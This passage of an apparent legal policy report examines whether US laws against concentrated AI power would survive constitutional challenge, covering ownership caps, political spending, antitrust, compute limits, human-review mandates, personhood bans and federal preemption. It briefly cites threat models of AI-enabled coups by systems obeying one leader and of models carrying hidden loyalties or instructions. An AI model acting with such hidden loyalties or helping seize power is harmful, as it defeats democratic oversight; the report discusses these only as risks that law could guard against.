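Congress still had to show that its fears were reasonable. After 18 more months of litigation and tens of thousands of pages of evidence, the Supreme Court upheld the rule by one vote in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997). The burden was small, since the stations added under the rule took up only 1.2% of cable channels. Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote but rejected the fair-competition argument, according to a case summary by FIRE, a free speech group. A drafter should therefore give a second reason besides fair competition, such as the public's need for several independent sources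 of information.

Courts have reviewed the Federal Communications Commission's limits on media ownership more strictly for cable than for broadcasting. In 1978 the Court let the FCC forbid a company from owning both a newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same community. The evidence of harm was inconclusive, but the Court accepted the agency's prediction that separate owners would provide more diverse views. That leniency rests on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and in *Turner* the Court declined to extend it to cable. When the FCC barred any cable operator from serving more than 30% of subscribers nationwide, a federal appeals court threw out the limit in *Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC* (2001). The agency had assumed that a new channel needs access to 40% of subscribers, which would justify a limit of 60% for a single operator. It reached 30% by assuming that operators might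 collude, without good evidence that they would. The FCC adopted the 30% limit again and lost in court in 2009. A legislature that caps a developer's share of computing power at 25% should be ready to explain why a higher cap, such as 50%, would not be enough.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the most recent ownership case, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent company gave up control of the American service. The justices knew of no case that treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of speech, but they assumed that the First Amendment applied because a ban would affect 170 million users. They found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. The government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data, which is unrelated to the content of videos.

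*TikTok* is of limited help to a drafter because the Court stressed how narrow its decision was and relied on a foreign adversary's control, a justification that a law against an American developer would lack. The Court also declined to endorse the government's other reason, that China might secretly manipulate what users see. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". The Court thus avoided a central worry about concentrated AI, that a company could quietly steer public opinion.

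### How a stated purpose can sink a law

In the 1970s, Congress limited individuals to $1,000 a year in independent spending for or against a federal candidate. One justification was that the limit would make people's influence on elections more equal. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court struck it down and held that government may not restrict some people's speech to raise the relative voice of others.

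The Supreme Court (2024) repeated in *Moody* that the rule applies to technology companies too. Texas had barred large platforms from removing posts based on viewpoint. The state openly said it wanted to correct the balance of opinion, and the bill's sponsor complained of "West Coast oligarchs" who silenced conservatives. The majority said this purpose would fail even intermediate scrutiny. It distinguished *Turner*, where Congress had wanted to keep local broadcasters in business, and added that many other interests could justify regulating platforms.

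The politics of this rule have changed. According to *First Amendment Inversion*, conservatives used to reject any government redistribution of opportunities to speak, while liberals accepted some for the sake of fairness. In *Moody*, Texas, a conservative state, wanted redistribution. People worried about AI companies' influence have a similar complaint, and courts would reject it under the same rule.

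So courts could treat two laws with identical rules differently because of their stated purposes. Suppose a state limits any one developer to 40% of the market for general-purpose chatbots. If the preamble refers to "a few companies' dominance of public debate", a judge may strike the law down on that basis alone. The law has a better chance if the preamble refers to outages, prices and the danger of depending on one supplier, and if hearings produced evidence about them. Sponsors' speeches matter too, and they counted against Texas. In *TikTok* the Court upheld a law with one safe and one doubtful purpose, because the record showed that Congress would have passed it for the safe one alone.

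A legislature can follow this advice and still be open about its motives. Concentration has real economic costs, and the *Buckley* rule only forbids restricting speech to balance influence, so it does not stop a legislature from saying that no company should control most hiring decisions. A ranking of job applicants that a developer sells to an employer is also much further from public debate than a social media feed. In 1985 the Court gave reduced protection to a credit report that an agency had sent to a few subscribers, partly because the report mattered only to the agency and those subscribers.

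### Political spending by AI companies

*Buckley* let Congress limit contributions to candidates, which can amount to bribes, but not independent spending. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gave corporations the same freedom, and lower courts soon allowed super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. A cap on what an AI company independently spends to defeat a legislator is therefore *barred*.

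*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked how AI super PACs used this freedom. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future, which has backers connected to OpenAI, and a rival network called Public First spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill as a member of New York's legislature. He lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost in November. The money evidently does not guarantee victory, but legislators who remember what happened to Bores may still hesitate to sponsor an AI bill.

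The Court loosened the rules further on 30 June 2026, when it struck down limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that limits on individuals' contributions and on corporate PACs remain. Corporations may still give to outside groups. Ballotpedia reports that Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, pointed to disclosure as an adequate safeguard against corruption.

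Disclosure is the best tool left. *Citizens United* upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one, so a law requiring super PACs to name the real source of their money is *open*. Current rules may have a gap. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. Congress also bars federal contractors from making political contributions, and a federal appeals court upheld that ban in 2015. The ban covers an AI company that sells directly to the government, but not its executives or investors.

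### Antitrust and what it misses

Antitrust law is the oldest American remedy for concentrated private power. But the Sherman Act allows a company to have a monopoly unless it acquired or keeps it by excluding rivals, rather than through a better product, good judgement or luck. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court described the chance to charge monopoly prices as part of what makes companies innovate.

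Under the Act, for example, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. A year later he barred Google from exclusive contracts, including ones for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

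None of this would help much against the three firms in the slow scenario. No firm has a monopoly, and each grew because employers preferred its models. If all three firms' models reject the same applicants because they were trained on similar data, the firms have not conspired. The Clayton Act, which blocks mergers that may substantially lessen competition, does not cover a company that grows by building its own data centres. Courts also look mainly for harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products, and the firms' models may be cheap and good.

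Congress could fill this gap. In the 1970s Senator Philip Hart proposed a law that would have presumed monopoly power wherever four or fewer companies had half the sales in an industry, and let a special court break them up without proof of misconduct. It never passed, but the Constitution was probably not the obstacle. The 1935 utility law, whose standard for shareholders' voting power the Court upheld in 1946, also made sprawling holding companies sell subsidiaries. In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the Court rejected arguments that this requirement exceeded Congress's power over commerce and took property unlawfully. Whether a breakup law for all large industries would be constitutional is *open*. Courts would probably apply the *Turner* test to one aimed only at chatbot companies.

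### Caps on ownership and computing power

A cap on concentration can work without a lawsuit. Federal banking law, for example, generally blocks a bank from buying a bank in another state if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's insured deposits. A similar law could stop any company from acquiring more than a set share of the country's AI chips. If it exempted internal growth, as the banking rule does, it would be easier to defend but also easier to avoid.

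The objection most likely to succeed against a cap on computing power is that AI companies need it the way newspapers need ink. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink, partly because an exemption left only a few large newspapers to pay it. If developers have speech rights in their models, a cap that applies only to training chatbots would face the same objection. A drafter can reduce the risk by covering all large users of advanced chips, including banks, drug companies and weather forecasters.

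Companies would also bring a takings claim. If government seizes or occupies property, it nearly always has to pay. The Court required payment even for raisins that growers had to hand over to support the market price, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). If government only restricts how owners use their property, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. Owners usually lose under that test. Claims over movable goods are especially hard to win, because the Court has said that people who deal in them should expect new regulation, even if it makes the goods worthless.

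Suppose a developer with 40% of the country's AI chips has two years to get down to 25%. It can sell the surplus at the market price, which limits its loss, though a forced sale of so many chips would push the price down. It would have a much stronger takings claim if the state confiscated the chips for a public computing centre. Even then, the usual remedy is compensation, so a successful claim makes a law expensive but seldom stops it. Overall, a compute cap is *burdened*, mainly because of the First Amendment and the need to justify where the cap is set.

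### Licences and access duties

Governments license banks, airlines and new drugs, and could require a licence to supply models for hiring or lending. The legal risk is prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking, which courts treat as the most serious kind of censorship. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that export licences for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint, although the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government then relaxed the rules. A licence to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would invite the same argument far more than a licence to sell automated credit decisions to banks.

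A licensing law should set specific conditions and a deadline for the agency's decision, because courts distrust schemes that let officials delay or refuse licences at will. Licensing can also concentrate power, since large companies can more easily afford the lawyers a licence requires, and an official who can withhold one has power over every applicant. So a licence to publish is *burdened* at best, while a licence for high-stakes commercial services is *open* if it avoids these problems.

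Access duties require a dominant company to serve its rivals. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, and in 2002 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's method of setting the price. A legislature could similarly require the largest cloud companies to rent chips to competing developers on equal terms. The companies could argue that this is a taking under *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which held that California had to pay farms for requiring them to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, because entry counted as a physical taking. The best reply is that cloud companies already invite customers in and would receive rent.

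Legislators probably have more room to require access to chips than access to speech. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two cases, in which a state could compel a shopping centre to admit students with petitions, but parade organisers could keep out marchers whose message they did not want. Courts would probably treat a duty to rent out chips like the shopping centre's duty to admit the students. A duty to include a rival's political answers in one's own chatbot is barred because it resembles forcing the organisers to accept those marchers.

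### Taxes on automation

A tax on automation could replace some of the income tax revenue that states would lose as AI takes over jobs, and it could slow automation. American employers already pay a similar tax, because their unemployment insurance taxes rise when they lay off more people.

Courts give legislatures great freedom over tax. In 2003 the Supreme Court unanimously let Iowa tax slot machines at racetracks at up to 36% while taxing those on riverboats at no more than 20%. Congress faces a harder constitutional problem because it must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which is hardly practical, and a yearly tax on the value of chips or models might count as direct. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court avoided deciding whether Congress may tax holdings of wealth without such a division. A tax on the use of computing power, or on each automated decision,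 is more likely to count as an excise, which only has to be uniform across the country.

A tax on newspapers' use of AI would conflict with *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. Legislatures could enact a broad automation tax, but they would have to define automation, which is the main difficulty. A tax based on layoffs, for example, would miss a company that never hires anyone and fall on older competitors that replace their workers.

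### Requiring a human to decide

The most direct way to preserve human influence is to require humans in particular jobs. Legislatures did this long before AI. Arkansas required railways to run many trains with a minimum crew that included a fireman, and kept the rule after the switch to diesel engines, which have no fire to tend. The railways called the rule a waste of money, but in 1968 the Supreme Court held that the legislature could decide whether the extra men made trains safer.

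California applied the idea to AI in its Physicians Make Decisions Act. Health insurers there may use software to review claims, but since 2025 a licensed professional has had to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers. The veto was a policy choice that no court had required.

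The most promising objection arises when a state openly says it is limiting automation to protect jobs. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether protecting one group from competition is a legitimate purpose by itself. The Second and Tenth Circuits say it is. In 2013, however, the Fifth Circuit struck down a Louisiana rule that let only funeral directors sell coffins, which had stopped a monastery from selling its own. Texas or Louisiana could therefore lose if it required human recruiters "to save recruiters' jobs." The state would be safer citing rejected applicants' interest in having someone who can hear their side and correct a mistake.

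Rules for hiring, credit and insurance that have such a purpose are *open*. A rule that only humans may write newspaper editorials is *barred* because it would dictate how a newspaper produces its speech. Whether human-review rules work depends on how the statute defines review, for example by specifying what the reviewer must read.

### Denying AI legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its government and courts to recognise AI, rivers, plants or animals as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would go further by preventing AI from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's director or officer, and by making human owners and developers responsible for the harm it causes. Company law in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, already requires every director to be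 a natural person.

These laws are *open*, since AI has no constitutional rights to assert against them. An AI company's objection that a ban on AI officers interferes with its management would almost certainly fail, because it is an objection to economic regulation. An out-of-state company has a somewhat better argument, because states usually leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it is incorporated.

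Laws denying AI legal personhood would achieve less than their supporters may hope. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has described how someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it without human members. More simply, a human director can sign whatever a model recommends. A ban would stop AI from accumulating wealth in its own name, which might matter a great deal later. But in the slow scenario, the three firms already have legal personhood, so their models don't need it.

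### Limits on the government's own AI

Governments can concentrate power too, and the Constitution often gives legislatures room to limit government use of AI. An agency has no free speech right against the legislature that created it, and no property of its own that the legislature could unlawfully take. New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2024 and the legislature amended soon afterwards, requires a public inventory of the state's AI systems and protects public employees from losing their positions to them. Such rules are *open*, although a state cannot impose them on federal agencies.

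The Due Process Clause may require some human involvement even without a statute. Houston's school district used a private company's secret algorithm to rate teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check whether their scores were right, and the district settled. But the clause protects individuals who stand to lose something, such as a job or a benefit, and would not prevent an agency from automating the work of thousands of officials.

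A legislature can also use the government's purchasing power. Federal law already lets agencies exclude a supplier from a competition to keep an alternative source available. A rule that no developer may receive more than a third of a state's spending on AI would be *open* if it applied equally to all suppliers. But under a 1996 decision, a government may not drop a contractor as punishment for its political speech.

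The limits are tighter when Congress restricts the president. Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power, command of the armed forces and the duty to see that the laws are carried out. Congress also has powers over these subjects, since it raises armies, makes rules for them and controls federal spending. Judges usually start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson reasoned that a president who defies Congress is at his weakest, and wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. The Court found such a power in 2015, when it held that Congress could not make the president contradict his own policy on whether Jerusalem belongs to Israel.

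*AI-Enabled Coups* describes the threat of a leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Congress could refuse to fund armed AI systems unless several officers must authorise their use. It could also forbid their use against Americans at home, much as the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts the use of the army to enforce the law. These clauses are probably *open*, because they concern money, equipment and domestic force. A clause specifying which systems the president must deploy in a particular battle is *burdened* or worse. Congress probably could not forbid a president from consulting a chatbot about pardons.

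Congress has so far been cautious. In its defence act for 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to conventional forces would keep people in positions where they can refuse an order. Congress should write the conditions into the statute rather than require one of its committees to approve each system, since the Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A president who can dismiss the officials who enforce the rule may still get around it.

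### Montana's right to compute

Some legal limits come from legislatures themselves. In April 2025 Montana adopted a Right to Compute Act, which covers state and local government restrictions on the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes. A restriction that infringes basic rights to property or free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test resembles strict scrutiny, but it applies to rules that would often get only rational basis review under the federal Constitution. A county that limited the size of a company's data centre because of the company's market power could therefore lose a case in Montana that it would win elsewhere.

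The Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or pass a specific exception. A right to compute in a state's constitution would be much harder to undo. In the same session, Montana's legislators also restricted how state and local government may use AI, including for manipulation and surveillance, and required human review of some decisions. They evidently worried more about officials having powerful computers than about companies having them. A legislature worried about both would have to write the right to compute more narrowly.

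## What a US state may do

Montana's legislators chose to limit their own power over AI, but federal law also limits what every state can do. Courts read the Constitution as protecting the national market from some state laws, Congress can override others, and no state can regulate the federal government. Congress faces none of these limits, so a clause that is *open* for Congress may be *barred* for California or New York.

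### Three arguments about interstate trade

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant commerce clause, which applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Companies can use it to challenge state laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state competitors, and courts nearly always strike such laws down. A state that exempted AI companies with local headquarters from its safety rules would very likely lose such a challenge.

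A company can also argue that a state controls business entirely outside its borders, for example by setting the price at which a developer in Texas sells a model to a bank in Florida.

Even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona ordered a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, although the company already packed them about 30 miles away in California and a new plant would have cost around $200,000. Arizona mainly wanted the boxes to carry its name, to improve its growers' reputation, and the Supreme Court held that this interest was too slight to justify the burden.

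### The pork case

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers made the arguments about outside control and excessive burden before the U.S. Supreme Court. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in stalls too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere. But the producers conceded that the law treats Californian and out-of-state farmers the same.

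The challengers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states. All nine justices refused. The Court reinterpreted the older cases that seemed to support such a rule as cases about discrimination against out-of-state commerce. In those cases, states had tied local prices of milk, liquor or beer to prices elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that virtually all state laws have some effect beyond the state's borders.

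The justices split over *Pike*. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought courts could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty, because the two have no common measure. Sotomayor and Kagan thought judges could do this kind of weighing, but they joined Gorsuch and Thomas in finding that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which a challenger must show first. Barrett thought the producers had alleged one. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson, agreed and wanted the appeals court to reconsider the claim under *Pike*. Six justices accepted balancing and five saw a substantial burden, but only four held both views, so the producers lost.

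Under the First Amendment, a law against concentration is safer if its preamble stresses prices and outages instead of democracy. Under *Pike*, however, a judge can more easily compare economic benefits with economic costs and find the benefits too small. The First Amendment is the greater danger for most AI laws, so the economic preamble is still the better choice, but the legislature should have figures to support it.

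### Appeals courts since 2023

Denning (2023) declared extraterritoriality dead in the subtitle of his commentary on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Some judges have not accepted this. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several Midwestern states, struck down a Minnesota law that limited what manufacturers could charge wholesalers for certain drugs. The law applied even when both companies were outside Minnesota, as long as the drug eventually reached someone in the state. The same year, however, the Ninth Circuit upheld a California law that stops the owners of licensed card rooms from holding more than a small stake in out-of-state casinos.

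The two rulings are compatible because California was deciding who could hold a Californian licence, whereas Minnesota was setting the terms of sales between outsiders. A footnote in *Ross* similarly describes the Illinois takeover law that the Court struck down in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) as one that directly regulated transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to Illinois.

Challengers can also invoke other constitutional clauses. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Kavanaugh suggested in *Ross* that laws like California's might raise questions under the Import-Export, Privileges and Immunities, and Full Faith and Credit Clauses. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument about state AI laws. No majority of the Court has adopted this argument.

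### The case against state frontier laws

Discrimination against out-of-state companies is the weakest objection to California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, since both apply to large developers wherever they are based. The RAISE Act falls mostly on Californian companies, but that is probably not enough to make it discriminatory. In *Exxon* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a commerce clause challenge to Maryland's ban on refiners running petrol stations, even though Maryland had no refiners of its own and the ban affected only out-of-state companies.

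The best-known case for striking down such laws comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and has helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) concede that few state AI proposals openly discriminate against out-of-state commerce, but argue that these laws control conduct outside the state and that their burdens outweigh their benefits.

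Their main example is the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in 2025. It covered any model deployed in the state. A Seattle developer that had never dealt with a New Yorker could therefore be liable if another company built a service on its model and offered it in New York. The coverage threshold also depended on a model's training cost, wherever the training took place.

Pork producers could keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a small AI developer can do neither, because it cannot write a safety protocol that applies only to New York or keep a model's weights out of the state once it has published them. It may also be unable to pass the costs on to customers, because many AI products are free. They say that residents get paperwork with no proven effect on safety in return.

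One error in their account is the claim that the four dissenters in *Ross* would have invalidated California's law, pointing to a cost increase of 9.2%, or as much as $348 million. As the Federalist Society notes, the dissenters wanted to send the case back so that a lower court could decide whether the producers had a valid claim under *Pike*. Under that approach, a company challenging a similar law today would get a chance to keep litigating, not a ruling that the law is invalid.

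### The replies

*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Law & AI, calls the argument "legally dubious". Bullock observes that its proponents tend to rely on *Pike* and the dissents in *Ross* rather than the majority opinion. *Pike* itself distinguished safety laws, an area where courts have long accepted local regulation. In his view, whether New York's protocols make anyone safer is a policy judgement, and a federal judge is unlikely to override the legislature's. Bullock accepts that a state could write an AI law that violates the clause, for instance by exempting its own companies.

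The argument about small developers has also weakened since, because SB 53 and the final version of the RAISE Act place most of their duties on large companies, which can afford a compliance department.

*State Regulation of Online Behavior* (Goldsmith and Volokh, 2023) argues that whether a state's internet law is upheld should generally depend on whether a service can tell, reliably and cheaply, which state a user is in. A service that can do so can apply each state's law to that state's users, or turn them away. The test was written for websites but suits chatbots well. In 1997 a federal judge struck down New York's ban on sending indecent material to minors online, partly because senders had no practical way to keep it out of New York. The Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that the case against state AI laws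 depends on an outdated assumption that online services cannot treat users differently by state, since platforms now tailor their products that way.

Goldsmith and Volokh's test works for rules about how a company serves its users, since a chatbot can show a warning only to Californians. The test is less helpful for rules about training, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California required every frontier model to pass a test for hidden loyalties, developers would be unlikely to build a separate model for Nevada, so California's rule would shape the model sold nationwide.

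The pork producers in *Ross* had the same problem. They sold cuts from a single pig in many states and said they could not easily trace which ones ended up in California, but the Court did not think this made the law invalid. A company that hosts its own model can also leave California. AI companies have held products back from the European Union for months while selling them elsewhere. Leaving California would be expensive, but *Ross* does not require that leaving be inexpensive.

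Open-weight models are the hardest case for a state. A developer in Seattle that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may have no customers in New York, so its position is close to that of the people in *Edgar* who had no connection to Illinois. A drafter can avoid most of the difficulty by limiting the duty to developers that offer the model to people in the state, directly or through a contract with another company. The law would then not cover some open-weight developers, but a court would be less likely to strike the whole law down.

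### Weighing a diffuse benefit

SB 53 has a local benefit that a judge can easily imagine, since a cyberattack on California's power grid would hurt Californians. A law against gradual disempowerment is harder to defend. About one American in nine lives in California, so most of the law's benefits would go to people in other states, and only local benefits count under *Pike*. The effects would also be small in any one year. A judge might also doubt that losing influence over institutions is a "safety" issue, in which case the special deference courts give safety laws would not apply.

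Such a law would still probably survive. The challenger must first prove that it imposes a substantial burden, and then that the burden is *clearly* excessive. Uncertainty therefore helps the state, whereas under strict scrutiny it counted against California's ban on violent video games. The law is more likely to fail when the burden is large and well documented but the benefits are only forecast.

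In a second article, *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain that judges rarely have the data to weigh a law's costs against its benefits. They want every state AI bill to come with an estimate of its costs, evidence of the harm and its size, and an account of the milder options that legislators rejected. This is good advice even for drafters who disagree with them on everything else, because the same record would help against a First Amendment challenge. But the lack of data also supports Gorsuch's view, because judges who cannot compare costs and benefits have little reason to overrule a legislature that has tried.

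### Attaching the duty to something local

A drafter can avoid most of these problems by regulating what happens in the state. In the slow scenario, a rule requiring employers to offer human review to people who apply for jobs in Ohio would burden mainly Ohio's employers and benefit Ohio's applicants. The developers could keep selling the same model everywhere. Such a rule is *open* under the commerce clause.

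Connecticut has taken this approach to another slow change. Since 1 October 2026, its employers have had to disclose whether AI played a part in the mass layoffs they report to the authorities (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The requirement costs little and concerns local jobs, and over several years the disclosures could provide some of the evidence needed for a stronger law.

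Limiting concentration is much harder for a state. A federal law could cap one company's share of the country's AI chips, but if New York did so, it would be deciding who may own a data centre in Texas. The Illinois law in *Edgar* let a state official block a takeover of a company even if none of its shareholders lived in Illinois. Five justices found the law's burden on interstate commerce excessive under *Pike*, and four also objected that it directly controlled commerce elsewhere. A state cap on national holdings is therefore *barred* in most cases. A cap on chips located within the state is *burdened*. It would probably survive a commerce clause challenge if it treated local and outside owners alike, but companies could avoid it by building in another state.

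States have more freedom over corporations they have created. In 1987 the Court upheld an Indiana takeover law that covered only Indiana corporations, so Delaware could require its corporations to have human directors even if they do all their business elsewhere. States also have more freedom when they spend their own money. The dormant commerce clause restricts a state when it regulates, but not when it buys, so it does not stop a state from capping each developer's share of its AI contracts or even from preferring local suppliers. But a state may not use a contract to control what the supplier does for other customers. It could require that the models its own agencies buy have no hidden instructions, but it probably could not require the supplier to stop selling models with hidden instructions to others.

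A state could not require companies to run models for local employers on local servers. In Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), the Supreme Court struck down a similar requirement as a burden on interstate commerce, after Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them.

### When Congress displaces state law

Preemption arises from laws Congress has passed, whereas judges infer the dormant commerce clause from Congress's silence. Congress can reverse their dormant commerce clause rulings by authorising the state laws they strike down. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress may say expressly which state laws it displaces. Courts also find preemption where nobody could obey both laws, where a state law obstructs a federal purpose, or where federal rules leave no room for state ones.

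In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, first for ten years and later for five. Farlow's *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"* recounts that the moratorium was part of President Trump's main budget bill until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Farlow thinks the commerce power clearly allowed it. The one serious objection rests on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may not dictate what state legislatures enact. A preemption clause has to regulate private parties. But Congress could do this by giving AI companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, so the objection would affect the moratorium's wording more than its result.

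Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act already preempts some state laws about AI. It bars states from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A judge struck down a California law requiring platforms to block election deepfakes on this ground, and a law requiring them to remove posts by swarms of AI agents would face the same objection. Section 230 probably does not protect a developer whose own model writes the text, because anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content loses the protection. The Supreme Court has never decided this question. A drafter who regulates developers and employers instead of platforms can mostly ignore Section 230.

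### The executive order of December 2025

After the moratorium failed, President Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws. Bullock explains that the order does not itself preempt any state law, because it only instructs federal officials.

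The instructions also have legal problems. The order asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards. An agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, quotes a firm supporter of preemption who thinks it "highly unlikely" that the Commission has such authority. The task force can use only arguments that companies could already make. Ropes & Gray (2026), in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State*, expects those arguments to meet significant obstacles in court.

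The federal government may deter states more effectively by withholding money than by suing them. The order threatens an estimated $21 billion or more in broadband grants that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had not authorised the condition. States that lose broadband money over their AI laws could make the same argument. But they might wait years for a ruling, which would be easier for California than for a small rural state. Bullock suggests that this prospect alone could discourage some states from legislating.

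Officials have been slow to carry out the order. In June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, complained that the Commerce Department's list was late, which was also delaying the Federal Communications Commission. The Federal Trade Commission released its part, a proposed policy statement, in July. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the statement warns companies that they may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state law. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, though a company could cite it in court. The Commission's theory would not apply to a rule that only requires employers to have a person review rejections, because such a rule does not change the model's outputs.

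### Colorado

Colorado was the only state whose law the order criticised by name. Its AI Act of 2024 would have made developers and users of high-risk systems guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, arguing in part that the law violated the commerce clause, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later.

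On 14 May Colorado replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission nevertheless singled out the old Act in its July proposal (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). Mills reported in October that the lawsuit was continuing, enforcement was on hold, and the state's attorney general was preparing rules under the new law.

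The Washington Legal Foundation counts the case as the task force's first victory. But this is weak evidence of what the Constitution allows, because the legislature repealed the Act and Governor Jared Polis had wanted major changes to it since he signed it. The case does show that a state can give up a law long before an appeals court rules on it. A drafter should therefore ask whether the law is valid and whether the state's attorney general and governor would defend it.

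### What the federal bills would leave to the states

A preemption clause can make federal rules a ceiling, which states cannot go beyond, or a floor, on which they can build. For most of 2026, the main proposals in Congress leaned towards ceilings. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan presented in June. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Trahan's support in July, was meant to set uniform standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

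The wording of the preemption clause determines which state laws against slow harms would survive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that this draft bill would have spared state laws of "general applicability" but could have displaced three states' laws for frontier developers. A new state law requiring developers to report on concentration would also have been at risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the bill the best federal safety framework so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

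By December the proposals had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and reports that none would preempt stronger state laws. None has passed, and Congress could still add a ban on stronger state laws during negotiations. Even a federal law that only sets a minimum standard might cause disputes, because a state law about a different kind of harm is not obviously a "stronger" version of a federal safety law. A state that wants to keep such a law should ask its members of Congress for a clause that explicitly preserves state laws on employment, competition and public contracts.

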